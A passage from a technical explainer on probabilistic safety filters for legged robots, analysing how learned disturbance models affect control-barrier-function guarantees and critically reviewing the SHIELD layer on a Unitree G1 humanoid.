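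## What changes when the disturbance distribution is learned

The bounds from Ville's and Freedman's inequalities hold if the layer meets the expected condition under the true distribution of the residual, which nobody knows. The layer calculates the average of h from a model that engineers have fitted to recordings of the robot, so it actually enforces

Ê[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ α·h(xₖ),

where Ê is the average over the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that a footstep will leave the robot, on average, 2 cm further from the pedestrian than it really does. The layer then accepts commands that fail the true condition, and the theorems no longer cover the robot.

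### Noise and model error

Even a perfect model couldn't predict the residual exactly, because the foot lands slightly differently each time. Statisticians call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty. Model error, or epistemic uncertainty, is the difference between the learned distribution and the true one. More recordings reduce the model error but not the randomness.

Random noise and errors in the learned average also add up differently over many steps. In the walking example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in h at each footstep adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.15 after ten footsteps, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A learned average that is 0.05 too high at every footstep adds up to an error of 0.48 over the same ten footsteps.

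For this reason, engineers can't average over model error as they do over noise. Suppose they think the learned average is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. These errors cancel when averaged, so the expected condition seems to hold at any single footstep. But the robot has only one true error, and if that error points towards the pedestrian, it does so at every footstep. The theorems require the average of h given everything that has happened so far, and after a few footsteps the robot's movements are evidence about which error it has. A layer that keeps giving both possibilities equal weight doesn't use this evidence.

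### The cost of model error

Let the model error ε be the most by which the learned average of h can exceed the true average at the next step. The expected condition on the learned model then gives

E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ Ê[h(xₖ₊₁)] − ε ≥ α·h(xₖ) − ε.

So at each step, h can lose up to ε on top of the random shortfall. The argument behind Freedman's bound still works if these losses come out of the shortfall budget L. They have the same weights as the shortfalls, so the budget falls from αᴷ·h(x₀) to

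L = αᴷ·h(x₀) − ε·(1 + α + α² + … + αᴷ⁻¹).

The rest of the formula stays the same. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues prove the bound for any system in which the average of h can fall a constant amount below α·h, and ε can replace that constant.

In the walking example, h is 1 now, α = 0.99, K = 10, δ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. The sum in brackets is 9.56, so a model error of 0.05 reduces the budget from 0.904 to 0.426, and Freedman's bound rises from about 14% to about 56%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε. (The arithmetic applies the theorem to the example's invented numbers and does not come from a published experiment.)

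| Model error ε | Position error per footstep | Budget L | Bound on the exit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.904 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 2 mm | 0.809 | 19% |
| 0.02 | 4 mm | 0.713 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 1.1 cm | 0.426 | 56% |
| 0.095 | 2.1 cm | Below zero | None |

An error of 1.1 cm per footstep, or 3.3 cm/s at three footsteps a second, is about as large as the 1.3 cm by which the simulated A1 fell behind its prediction at each model step. With ε = 0.05, the budget runs out at the nineteenth footstep, after about six seconds, and the bound gives no guarantee from then on.

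If engineers know ε, they can add it to the condition:

Ê[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ α·h(xₖ) + ε.

The true process then meets the expected condition again, and the original 14% applies. This rule has the same form as the tightened worst-case rule, with ε in place of δ, so it also lets the robot stand still only where h is at least ε/(1 − α). With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.99, the robot needs h ≥ 5, or a clearance of 1.4 m.

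The bounds δ and σ must also hold for the true distribution, but engineers can set them high. Cosner and colleagues note that their guarantee holds under any change in the distribution that stays within both bounds. So the learned distribution can have the wrong shape as long as δ and σ are large enough and it doesn't overestimate the average of h.

Most of the error in that average is likely to come from the predicted position rather than the predicted spread. In the A1 simulation, the path has h = 0.5² − y². If the robot will end up 41 cm from the middle on average and the model predicts 40 cm, the learned average of h is 0.0081 too high. A model that left out the A1's random spread would overstate the average by at most 0.00055, about a fifteenth as much.

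### Deterministic regression

To learn a residual, engineers run the robot, record where it ends up at each step, and subtract the reduced-order model's prediction. They then fit a model to these differences. In deterministic regression, the simplest approach, a neural network predicts a single residual for each state.

Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, used this method to make AMBER-3M walk on stepping stones. AMBER-3M is a two-legged robot that is 137 cm tall, weighs 22 kg and walks in a vertical plane. The barrier functions kept the swinging foot inside an interval around the next stone, and the interval narrowed as the step went on. For each barrier function, the network learned one number, the effect of the model's error on that function's rate of change, rather than the error in the whole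 state.

The controller was given a stone width of 8 cm. Without learning, the robot violated the barrier by up to 9.2 cm. After two rounds of collecting data and retraining, the worst violation was 1.9 cm. In a simulation where the limbs' inertia was ten times larger than the model assumed, three rounds reduced the worst violation from 2.0 cm to 0.3 cm. A fixed worst-case margin also kept the simulated robot safe, but the robot walked with harsh foot strikes and an over-bent torso.

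The 1.9 cm is model error that remains after learning. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues rely on a version of input-to-state safety, in which the possible violation grows with the largest remaining error. They allowed for this possible violation by using physical stones 10 cm wide.

Their network minimised the average absolute error, which they chose because outliers affect it less than other measures. A network trained this way learns the median residual, but the expected condition needs the mean. In the earlier gamble, the median clearance is 0.3 m and the mean is 0.23 m, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the rare collision is. Their choice was reasonable for a filter that doesn't use averages, but if a filter does use them, the outliers may be the stumbles that matter most.

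### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution instead of a single number. It starts from a broad distribution over possible functions and narrows it with each data point. The predicted distribution is narrow near recorded states and wide far from them, so its width gives engineers an estimate of the model error, which an ordinary network doesn't provide.

*Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) extends the chance-constraint method of Khojasteh and colleagues. Its Gaussian process learns both how a system moves by itself and how it responds to commands, and the layer can enforce the chance constraint by solving a convex problem. The method also calculates how long the robot can keep using one command.

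*ProBF* used a Gaussian process to learn how the residual affects the barrier function of a Segway platform. This halved the number of safety violations compared with a deterministic neural network, a substantial gain for a proof of concept.

The probabilities in these methods depend on assumptions in the Gaussian process, such as how smoothly the residual varies with the state. Forces on the robot do not vary smoothly during a footstep, because they jump when the foot lands. If the assumed smoothness is wrong, the predicted distribution can be too narrow even where there is plenty of data.

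### Variational autoencoders and the slung load

A conditional variational autoencoder generates random samples of the residual. It draws a random vector z, called a latent variable, and combines it with the robot's state to produce a normal distribution over residuals. Different values of z give different distributions, so the overall distribution can have several peaks. During training, a separate network, the encoder, estimates which values of z could have produced each recorded residual. Training makes the recorded residuals likely under the model and penalises the encoder for favouring values of z that the model would rarely draw in that state.

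The latent variable can represent something missing from the robot's state. Suppose a drone carries a load on a rope, and the load pulls it 3 cm to the left or 3 cm to the right with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 1 cm around each value. A deterministic network trained to minimize mean squared error would predict zero, while an autoencoder can learn both possibilities. The full distribution has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 cm² (the variance within each possibility plus the variance between them), so its standard deviation is about 3.2 cm.

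Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, tested this on a real quadrotor. A hundred times a second, their layer drew 200 samples of z on the drone's onboard computer, calculated the mean and covariance of the residual, and used both in the Jensen-corrected condition.

The training data was about two minutes of flight by a human pilot. In the first test, the drone was dropped from about 2 m, and the filter had to keep it from hitting the ground. A filter with no learned residual became unsafe almost immediately. A deterministic network and the autoencoder both kept the drone safe and behaved almost identically over at least 50 trials each. The residual was large in this test but varied little, so a single prediction was enough.

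In another test, the drone carried an unmodelled 0.55 kg load on a rope, which sometimes swung to nearly 90 degrees. The measured state did not include the load's position or velocity, so the same state could have very different residuals. Averaged over 14 trajectories, the autoencoder's filter had no safety violations, while the filter with the deterministic network did.

The experiment is good evidence that a filter should account for spread when the state leaves out something important. It is weaker evidence for using a generative model to do so, because the deterministic filter it was compared with had no covariance correction. Cosner and colleagues did not fly the load with a filter that used a constant mean and covariance, although they had included one in the drop test. Fourteen runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 20%.

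They measured the model error directly in a simpler simulation, where they knew the true distribution. After three minutes of data, the learned mean was off by about 0.045 on average, when the true mean varied between −1 and 1. A diffusion model, a slower kind of generative model, was off by about 0.059. Engineers don't know the true distribution for a real robot, so they cannot measure ε directly.

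### The filter changes the data

Engineers usually record training data while the robot walks under its ordinary controller, as Yang and colleagues did for SHIELD. When the safety layer runs, it changes the commands, so the robot may move in ways the recordings don't include. This difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use is called distribution shift.

This can go wrong when the robot lags behind its commands. Suppose its speed responds with a time constant of half a second, as in the earlier example. While it walks steadily at 0.5 m/s, the reduced-order model is correct and the residual is zero. Then the layer cuts the command to 0.2 m/s because a pedestrian is close. Over the next 0.1 s the robot travels 4.7 cm instead of the predicted 2 cm. The residual is now 2.7 cm towards the pedestrian, but a model trained on steady walking would still predict zero.

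The learned model can be accurate on average across the recordings and still be wrong almost every time the filter brakes. Cosner and colleagues assume that the distribution of the residual depends on the state but not on the command, which they describe as a common assumption in discrete-time robust control. Under that assumption, the model cannot represent a residual that appears when the command changes suddenly. Adding the command to the model's inputs solves this only if the recordings include sudden braking.

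A natural remedy is to collect new data with the filter running and retrain the model. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues did this in each round on AMBER-3M. They note that a biped cannot supply very diverse data, because it walks only with a fairly narrow range of inputs and other inputs could damage it. But retraining changes the filter, which changes the commands and the residual. They did not prove that the process converges, and left that to future work, along with keeping the robot close to states it has already visited.

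The same mismatch appears in reinforcement learning when a filter changes the action a network proposes before the robot executes it. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the executed actions to train the network that estimates future reward, and penalise the other network for proposing actions that the filter would have to change.

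### Margins from held-out errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from errors on data that engineers kept out of training. For each held-out step, they calculate how far h fell below the learned average, Ê[h(xₖ₊₁)] − h(xₖ₊₁). They sort these errors and choose a high value q from the list. The layer then enforces

Ê[h(xₖ₊₁)] − q ≥ α·h(xₖ).

With 99 held-out steps and a failure probability of 5%, q is the 95th smallest error. If the next step is like the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it exceeds q with probability at most 5%. The barrier condition then holds at the next step with probability at least 95%. This holds for any network and any shape of the distribution. The errors include both noise and model error, so engineers don't have to separate the two.

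This guarantee is a chance constraint on one step, so its failure probabilities add up over multiple footsteps. For ten footsteps at 5% each, the union bound is 50%. Lowering that to 1% requires a failure probability of 0.1% per footstep, which takes at least 999 held-out footsteps. A robot can walk that many in about five and a half minutes, so collecting the data is not the main difficulty.

The phrase "like the held-out ones" assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the steps does not change their joint probability. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption too strong for data from a moving robot, because successive errors are correlated and the residual can change over time. For example, a slippery patch of floor produces several large errors in a row. Distribution shift also breaks the assumption. If the held-out steps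 come from steady walking, q does not allow for the unexpected 2.7 cm that the robot travels when the filter brakes.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% guarantee is an average over all steps. If the robot is close to a person on 5% of its steps, a margin that fails on all of those steps and no others still meets the guarantee. Engineers who care about close encounters should therefore compute q from recordings of close encounters, and they need enough of them.

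Kushwaha and Biron used a Koopman model, which describes the state with additional features so that its motion becomes approximately linear, and took the margin from a high quantile of held-out errors. On two simulated cart-and-pole tasks, their method had no constraint violations and matched or exceeded the reward of a network trained without constraints. On simulated running and walking robots, where the margins were large and the filter often had to use its slack variable, the method reduced violations only in some settings.

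They sensibly suggest that engineers use the size of the margin as a warning before training the controller. A large q means the model predicts the barrier function poorly, and enforcing the condition more strictly won't improve its predictions.

### The worst distribution near the learned one

Another approach requires the expected condition to hold for every distribution close to the learned one. These distributions form an ambiguity set, and a barrier condition that holds for all of them is called distributionally robust.

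The Wasserstein distance is one way to measure how close two distributions are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every residual in the learned distribution moves 1 cm towards the pedestrian, the Wasserstein distance is 1 cm. It is also 1 cm if one residual in ten moves 10 cm and the rest stay where they are.

This gives a simple margin. If h changes by at most ℓ per metre, and the true distribution is within a distance r of the learned one, then

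E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ Ê[h(xₖ₊₁)] − ℓ·r.

So ℓ·r is a valid value of the model error ε. In the walking example, the barrier function has a slope of at most about 7 per metre, so a distance of 7 mm gives ε ≈ 0.05. If the layer adds ε to the condition, the true process meets the expected condition and Freedman's bound applies unchanged.

When r = 0, the condition is the expected condition on the learned model. As r grows, the set of distributions includes more pessimistic ones, and eventually the one in which the worst possible residual always occurs. If engineers also exclude residuals outside a bounded set, the condition then becomes the worst-case condition for that bounded set.

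The table compares the margins in the walking example with α = 0.9, assuming that the learned average is 0.05 too high, that the noise is roughly normal with σ = 0.1, and that h never falls more than 0.5 below its true average.

| Condition on the learned model | Amount subtracted from the learned average | Closest the robot may stand |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, with no correction | 0 | At the edge |
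| Expected, for every distribution within 7 mm | 0.05 | 10 cm |
| Conformal margin, 95% | 0.21 | 48 cm |
| Conformal margin, 99% | 0.28 | 66 cm |
| Worst-case | 0.55 | 1.6 m |

With α = 0.99, only the two expected conditions allowed the robot to stand anywhere, because the others would require h to exceed its maximum of 10.

The weak point of the ambiguity set is the choice of r. More data justifies a smaller r, but only if the data come from the distribution that the robot will encounter in use. An r based on recordings of steady walking is too small for the same reason that the conformal margin is.

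Leung and Paré (2025), in *Energy‑Aware Bayesian Control Barrier Functions for Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Dynamics*, use a set of models instead of a set of distributions. They fit a Gaussian process and take a credible set, which contains the true model with a chosen probability given the data. The layer must then satisfy the barrier inequality for every model in the set. This is a worst-case condition over the model error, but the error bound comes from data instead of an engineer's guess. Their tests simulated a mass on a spring, so they show little about whether such a set would leave a walking robot enough freedom to move.

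### Adapting while the robot moves

Engineers can also train the model while the robot is in use, so that it learns from the robot's current behaviour with the filter running. Pan and colleagues fly a 38 g quadrotor in a figure of eight between two obstacles, in wind of 7.6 m/s. A neural network learns the residual from scratch during the flight. The network updates twice a second, the conformal margin ten times a second and the command a hundred times a second. The margin is wide when the network's predictions are poor and shrinks as they improve.

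A safety layer can adapt to changing conditions with weighted conformal prediction, which gives older errors less weight. Each error has ρ times the weight of the next more recent one, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The smaller the allowed failure probability, the more slowly the layer must forget old conditions. This is because the formula always assigns at least 1 − ρ of the total weight to the possibility that the next error is infinitely large, so a 95% margin is finite only if ρ is at least 0.95. A 99.9% margin requires ρ to be at least 0.999, and an error from 700 steps ago then still counts at least about half as much as the latest one.

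The weights also don't fully replace exchangeability. In general, the true coverage can fall below the stated level by an amount that depends on how much the distribution has changed, and the weights only reduce that amount. Pan and colleagues state their guarantee at the full confidence level, but they assume that the dynamics and the trajectory are smooth, which is more plausible for a small drone in wind than for a robot whose feet hit the ground three times a second.

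*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) chooses among up to 250,000 models prepared in advance, for example with different payloads or wind speeds. At each step, the layer compares how well each model would have predicted the most recent movements and keeps those whose error is within a tolerance η of the lowest. The command has to satisfy the barrier condition for every model that remains.

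When the tolerance η is 0, the layer uses only the best-fitting model, and as η grows it guards against more of the bank, until it enforces a worst-case condition over all the candidates. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if the layer can always find a command and the retained set always contains at least one candidate whose prediction for h is no more optimistic than the truth. They show that if the bank contains such a candidate, a large enough η will retain it, but the layer cannot calculate that η while the robot is running, and they chose η by experiment. For barrier functions that respond to a command only after several steps, the safety proof also needs a condition on how the dynamics change.

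In their simulation, a quadrotor with an unknown payload flew through wind that reversed abruptly. Their filter kept it safe and brought it to the goal from every random starting point, as did a filter that knew the true dynamics. The adaptive and robust filters they compared it with succeeded in 0% to 88% of runs. They also tested their filter on a small quadrotor that released a swinging payload and on a model race car on surfaces with different friction.

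For a humanoid, keeping several candidate models seems more useful than picking the one that fits best. While the robot walks steadily, a model with a short tracking lag and a model with a long one predict the same movement, so recent data can't show which is right. If the layer kept only the best-fitting model, it might select the short lag by chance and brake too late. With a positive tolerance, it keeps both and brakes early enough for the longer lag.

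Both methods still need time to adjust after a sudden change. In the filter of AL-Sunni and colleagues, movements from before the change affect the ranking until new ones have filled the comparison window. At ten ticks a second, a window of ten movements takes a second to refill. If the robot steps from carpet onto wet tiles, it can lose its footing before then.

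## SHIELD: an expected-safety layer on a humanoid robot

SHIELD trains an autoencoder once, on about six minutes of walking, to learn the residual, and keeps its weights fixed while the robot is in use. The autoencoder's predictions still change as the robot moves because it takes the robot's last four states and commands as input.

The work dates from May 2025. A shorter workshop paper, *Towards Dynamical Safety on Humanoids with Stochastic Controllers with SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), describes the same algorithm and robot tests without the simulation or the theorem for a single obstacle. Cosner, a co-author, adapted the full paper for a chapter of his thesis, and the thesis record lists the paper as a preprint.

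### From the laser scanner to the walking command

A laser scanner on the G1 measures points on the surfaces around the robot. The onboard computer groups points that lie close together (a method called Euclidean clustering) and treats each group as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m. A tracking camera estimates the robot's position and heading. The robot's radius is 0.38 m, so its clearance to a pedestrian is the distance between their centres minus 0.68 m.

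Because the layer edits only the velocity command, Yang and colleagues could run it with both the walking controller that Unitree ships with the robot and a neural network controller that they trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with standard rewards. Each controller needed its own recordings and residual model.

### Training the residual model

SHIELD uses the three-number model of position and heading, but it writes the residual as a velocity error:

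xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·(uₖ + dₖ).

If the user asks for 0.5 m/s and the robot walks at 0.4 m/s, d is −0.1 m/s in the forward direction.

The recent history helps the autoencoder account for tracking lag. Two successive positions give the robot's speed, which a single position does not, and comparing that speed with the command shows whether the robot is still slowing down. If the recordings include sudden braking, the network can therefore use recent positions and commands to predict the extra 2.7 cm in the earlier braking example, which it could not do from the current position alone. Yang and colleagues report that the history greatly improved the model's accuracy on the humanoid, but they do not quantify the improvement.

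The commands in the training data are the user's, before any filtering. The team says this is why they do not have to retrain the network in rounds, as Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues did for AMBER-3M. Avoiding retraining saves a lot of work on a robot that someone has to supervise, but it relies on the robot responding to filtered commands the same way as to unfiltered ones.

### One tick of the algorithm

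When SHIELD is running, it repeats these steps at every tick:

1. Locate the obstacles, calculate the barrier value for each, and keep the lowest value, h, and the obstacle it belongs to.
2. At every K-th tick, calculate the covariance of the residual from the autoencoder's samples, and find the decay factor α that meets the target risk.
3. Read the user's command and subtract the mean residual from it.
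4. Calculate the direction e from the nearest obstacle to the robot, and the curvature bound λ.
5. Find the command closest to the adjusted one that satisfies the safety condition.
6. Send that command to the walking controller.

On the G1, the layer filtered commands at 100 Hz but updated the mean and covariance only every 1.2 seconds (0.83 Hz), so it used the same estimates for about 120 commands. At 0.5 m/s, the robot walks 60 cm in that time. The estimates can capture a lasting error, such as a controller that always walks too slowly, but not a sway that reverses with every footstep.

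### The barrier near one obstacle

SHIELD uses the saturating barrier function from the walking example, h = 10 × (1 − exp(−0.5 × clearance)). Yang and colleagues chose this smooth form to reduce chattering, in which the robot jerks back and forth as the nearest obstacle keeps changing.

SHIELD replaces the pedestrian's disc with a straight wall that touches it on the side facing the robot, as the biped simulation by Cosner and colleagues did. The clearance is then the distance to the wall along e, and h is concave in position, so the optimisation is convex.

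When the robot moves sideways, its distance to the wall is slightly less than the true clearance. If the robot starts with 50 cm of clearance and moves 30 cm sideways, the true clearance increases to about 54 cm, but the distance to the wall is still 50 cm. At the next tick, the layer calculates a new direction e, and the wall turns with the robot.

The exponential function also has to change beyond the wall. Deep inside the pedestrian's disc, its curvature grows without limit, and the covariance correction needs a curvature bound. SHIELD uses the exponential only up to the pedestrian's centre, where h is about −4.1, and continues it as a straight line from there. This leaves the function concave and caps its curvature at

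λ = 10 × 0.5² × exp(0.5 × 0.68) ≈ 3.5.

### Choosing α from a target risk

With SHIELD, engineers pick P, the highest acceptable probability that the robot leaves the safe set in the next K steps. The layer then solves Freedman's bound for α, which engineers pick by trial and error in many other safety filters.

Freedman's bound falls steadily as α rises, so it equals P for at most one α. No simple formula gives that value, because α appears in both the base and the exponent. SHIELD solves for α with Brent's method, a standard numerical routine that shrinks an interval containing the solution until it is small enough.

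The table shows the results for the walking example, with δ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and K = 10.

| Target risk over K steps | α at a clearance of 21 cm (h = 1) | α at a clearance of 71 cm (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.938 |
| 10% | None | 0.896 |
| 20% | 0.978 | 0.876 |
| 50% | 0.928 | 0.832 |

For the same target, α is higher when the robot is closer to the pedestrian, so the layer lets the robot move freely in open space and slows its approach near people. A fixed α cannot adjust in this way. Yang and colleagues show in a plot that a lower target or a larger variance also raises α.

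At 21 cm, a target of 10% cannot quite be met, because the bound is 10.02% even if the average of h never falls (α = 1). There is also no solution once a person has stepped inside the safety distance, because the bound requires a positive h at the start. The published algorithm has no step for either case, and a robot used among people will encounter both.

The result depends heavily on the shortfall bound δ. Yang and colleagues derive it from the robot's longest possible footstep, which they can measure. If one footstep can change h by at most some amount in either direction, the true next value and the predicted average both lie within that amount of the current value. δ is therefore twice that amount, the most the two can differ.

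For example, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s with three footsteps a second moves 17 cm per footstep. If its clearance is 21 cm, one footstep straight toward the pedestrian lowers h from 1 to about 0.22, so δ is about 1.6 instead of the 0.5 assumed in the table. Targets below about 28% would then be unreachable at that distance.

Yang and colleagues use the largest variance in their recordings, although the algorithm as printed passes the latest learned covariance to the root finder. The largest recorded value is the safer choice because the theorem requires a bound that holds at every step.

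Each α covers only a window of K steps. At the end of the window, the layer reads the current h and solves for a new α. Yang and colleagues use the union bound to add up the risks of successive windows.

### Two uses of the learned model

The autoencoder's samples provide a mean and a covariance. The mean improves tracking of the walking velocity the user asked for. Safety requires both the mean and the covariance.

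For tracking, SHIELD looks for the command that minimises the average squared distance between the position the user wants and the position the robot reaches. This average splits into two parts:

average squared error = (distance from the target to the average position)² + total variance of the position.

If the command does not affect the variance, the best command makes the average position equal to the target. The layer does this by subtracting the mean residual from the user's command. If the robot tends to walk 0.1 m/s too slowly, the layer turns a command of 0.5 m/s into 0.6 m/s.

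To test this part, Yang and colleagues sent the G1 a fixed sequence of velocity commands and plotted the measured velocities with and without the correction. With the correction, the G1 followed the commands noticeably better. They do not give an average error, so it is hard to say how much better.

The two uses are independent. Engineers could run the tracking correction on a robot that has no safety rule, or run the safety filter on the user's original command. When both run, they can conflict. The tracking correction speeds up a slow robot even if it is heading for a pedestrian, and the filter then has to slow it down.

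The safety condition must also include the mean residual, because the robot's average next position depends on it. The condition in the paper's text includes it, but the filter in the printed algorithm checks only the position that the command alone would produce. This may just be shorthand, but implementing the algorithm as printed would give a different filter.

With a clearance of 30 cm, α = 0.99 and ticks 0.01 s apart, the condition without the small covariance correction allows an average approach speed of 0.32 m/s. If the robot tends to walk 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, the condition in the text limits the command to 0.22 m/s, so the robot approaches at 0.32 m/s. The printed version allows a command of 0.32 m/s, so the robot approaches at 0.42 m/s. If the robot tends to walk slower than commanded, the printed version is too cautious.

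### A smaller covariance correction

The full condition is

h(average next position) − (λ/2) × (variance of the position along e) ≥ α × h now.

The general Jensen correction uses the sum of all variances. Yang and colleagues prove that for a single obstacle the variance along e is enough. The proof uses the same Taylor expansion as before and differs only in the curvature term. The distance to a straight wall does not change when the robot moves parallel to it or turns on the spot, so h is curved only in the direction e, and deviations in other directions do not affect the average.

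Suppose the robot walks straight at a pedestrian. Its next position has a standard deviation of 2 cm towards the pedestrian and 4 cm from side to side, and its heading has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. With λ = 3.5, the general correction is 0.0079 and the correction along e is 0.0007.

These corrections matter relative to how far h may fall in one step, which is 0.01 when h = 1 and α = 0.99. The general correction would use about 79% of this allowance, and the smaller one uses 7%. If the pedestrian were standing beside the robot instead, the sway would be along e and the smaller correction would rise to 0.0028, or 28% of the allowance. The layer is therefore more cautious about sway that could carry the robot into somebody.

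The remaining optimisation is very easy because the condition again amounts to a cap on the speed towards the obstacle. The robot therefore slides past a pedestrian if the user steers it slightly to one side, but slows to a halt if the user steers it exactly at the pedestrian's centre.

The theorem covers one obstacle. When there are several, the layer applies the condition only to the nearest. At 0.5 m/s and 100 Hz, the robot moves 5 mm per tick, so if it drifts towards another person, that person soon becomes the nearest obstacle. This is probably why the method also works with several obstacles in practice, as Yang and colleagues report. They leave a proof for that case to future work.

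### The simulation

In the simulation, the robot is a point whose motion is the reduced-order model's prediction plus random noise. The noise comes from a Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. Yang and colleagues clipped its tails because the theorem requires bounded shortfalls. The robot has a target forward speed of 0.5 m/s and moves among randomly placed obstacles. The radii of the robot and the obstacles vary.

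They ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps of 0.01 s each, with K = 10 and δ = 1. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, long enough to cover 10 m without obstacles. For a range of target risks, they measured the distance travelled in the commanded direction and the share of all steps on which h was negative.

Raising the target risk traded safety for progress, as intended. The robot travelled further and violated the safety condition more often, but the share of violating steps stayed well below the target.

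The theorem's bound, however, applies to each window of ten steps rather than to single steps, and one violating step is enough for a window to fail. The share of failed windows could therefore be up to ten times the reported share of violating steps, as it would be if every window contained exactly one violation. Violations tend to come in runs, which would make the difference smaller, but the share of failed windows would have been the better figure to report.

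Setting δ = 1 probably accounts for some of the gap between the target and the measured risk. At the edge of the safe set, it corresponds to an unexpected movement of about 19 cm within a hundredth of a second. The clipped noise may never have caused a movement nearly that large, and a bound that allows for such jumps will overestimate the risk.

The noise had zero mean, and the simulated system had no lag. The simulation therefore tests how SHIELD chooses α, but not the autoencoder or the correction for the mean residual. Only the robot tests can provide evidence about those.

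### Tests on the G1

In the controlled indoor tests, the G1 had to walk past fixed obstacles without touching them. A* ("A star"), a standard search algorithm for finding a short route on a map, planned a path through the free space, and the desired velocity always pointed to the next point on that path. The team compared three set-ups:

| Set-up | With a single obstacle |
|---|---|
| A* path, no filter | The robot did not fully clear the obstacle, because it drifted off the path |
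| A* path with a plain barrier filter | The robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal |
| A* path with SHIELD | The robot cleared the obstacle completely |

The plain filter assumed a residual of zero and used a fixed α. Yang and colleagues link the overcautious runs to α = 0.99. At 100 ticks a second, with the same barrier function as SHIELD, this α caps the approach speed at about 0.1 m/s when the clearance is 10 cm. A path that skims the obstacle keeps directing the robot inwards, and the filter keeps slowing it. With α = 0.9, the cap would not affect a robot approaching at 0.5 m/s until it was 5 cm from the edge. The robot would then be a tenth of a second from the edge, but it needs several tenths to slow down.

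The results were similar with several obstacles. The layer was strict only when the robot was close to one, so the robot moved more fluidly.

The tests show that SHIELD can take a G1 past obstacles that the same robot hits with other settings. Yang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran or how often the robot collided in any of the set-ups, so the failure rate cannot be compared with the target risk.

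SHIELD adds the mean residual, the covariance correction and a varying α to the plain filter, and the comparison also does not show which of these made the difference. In the simulated A1 example, the mean residual mattered far more than the covariance correction, and the same could be true here. A plain filter that also used the measured mean, with a fixed α between the two extremes, would have been a stronger baseline and would need no autoencoder.

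The outdoor tests took place among pedestrians, whom the robot detected using only its own sensors. For safety, an operator controlled the robot with a joystick. In some tests, the operator steered it directly at people, and it avoided them. In others, the operator gave no command, and the robot stood still until somebody came within its safety distance.

At that point h is negative, and the barrier condition makes the robot back away even without a command. If somebody stands 10 cm inside the safety distance, the robot has to retreat at about 0.1 m/s when α is 0.99 and at about 1 m/s when α is 0.9. A lower α therefore lets the robot approach a person faster outside the safety distance and makes it retreat faster inside it.

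The outdoor tests convincingly show that the whole chain, from laser scanner to footsteps, works on a real pavement. But there are no trial counts, and the pedestrians presumably avoided the robot too.

Later in 2025, two of SHIELD's lead developers moved the filter into training with *CBF-RL*. Yang and colleagues write that they did this partly because noise in the robot's estimate of its own state makes runtime filters hard to use on hardware. But their simulations suggest that a runtime filter is still useful. In 1,000 random test environments, a point robot trained with both the filter and the added reward reached its goal 99.0% of the time with the filter left on after training, and 92.7% with it off. For a robot trained with the filter but without the added reward, switching the filter off cut the success rate from 98.8% to 38.7%.

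## Which assumptions behind SHIELD's guarantee hold on the robot

The target risk P that engineers choose for SHIELD limits the actual risk only if no single shortfall in h exceeds δ, the variance of h at the next step is at most σ², and every command meets the expected condition under the true mean of h. The robot must also know where the pedestrian is.

### A footstep, a fall and the shortfall bound

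Yang and colleagues consider the shortfall bound the more restrictive of the two assumptions about δ and σ, but they argue that it generally holds because even the worst fall would produce a bounded error. Their footstep-based δ is about 1.6 at a clearance of 21 cm.

The argument about falls works well if a step is one tick of 0.01 s. If the G1 is modeled as a weight on top of a 0.7 m rod that topples while moving at 0.5 m/s, the weight's horizontal speed peaks at about 1.5 m/s. It moves at most about 1.5 cm in a tick, less than a tenth of a 17 cm footstep, so a δ based on footsteps is much larger than a 100 Hz filter needs. A δ of about 0.1, which corresponds to 2 cm near the edge of the safe set, would probably be enough.

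A fall breaks a different assumption. Once the robot is toppling towards somebody, it moves further in that direction every tick, and no velocity command stops it. At a clearance of 21 cm, h then drops by up to 0.07 per tick, while the expected condition with α = 0.99 allows an average drop of 0.01. The theorem then no longer applies, however well δ covers each tick. Engineers can fix this by adding the probability of a fall during the window to the bound, but they have to measure how often the robot falls.

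### The largest variance in six minutes

Yang and colleagues describe the assumption about σ as "not very restrictive". Almost any disturbance has some finite variance, but it is hard to find a value of σ that holds in every state the robot might reach. SHIELD's value comes from about six minutes of recorded walking.

At three footsteps a second, six minutes is about 1,080 footsteps. If the robot never stumbled in that time, its true stumble rate could still be as high as one in 360 footsteps, or one every two minutes (at 95% confidence, if stumbles are independent). We can infer little about stumbles from the largest recorded variance.

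Freedman's bound is sensitive to σ. In the walking example, with h = 1, α = 0.99, δ = 0.5 and K = 10, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the bound from 14% to 46%.

Engineers who don't trust the recordings can derive both δ and σ from the largest possible disturbance, as Cosner and colleagues do. σ is then always half of δ, so with δ = 0.5, σ is 0.25 and the bound is 58%. Most of the difference between 58% and 14% therefore comes from trusting the recordings.

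### The average comes from a model

The expected condition requires the average of h given everything that has happened so far, including every joint angle and velocity. SHIELD's learned mean uses much less information and stays fixed for 1.2 s at a time.

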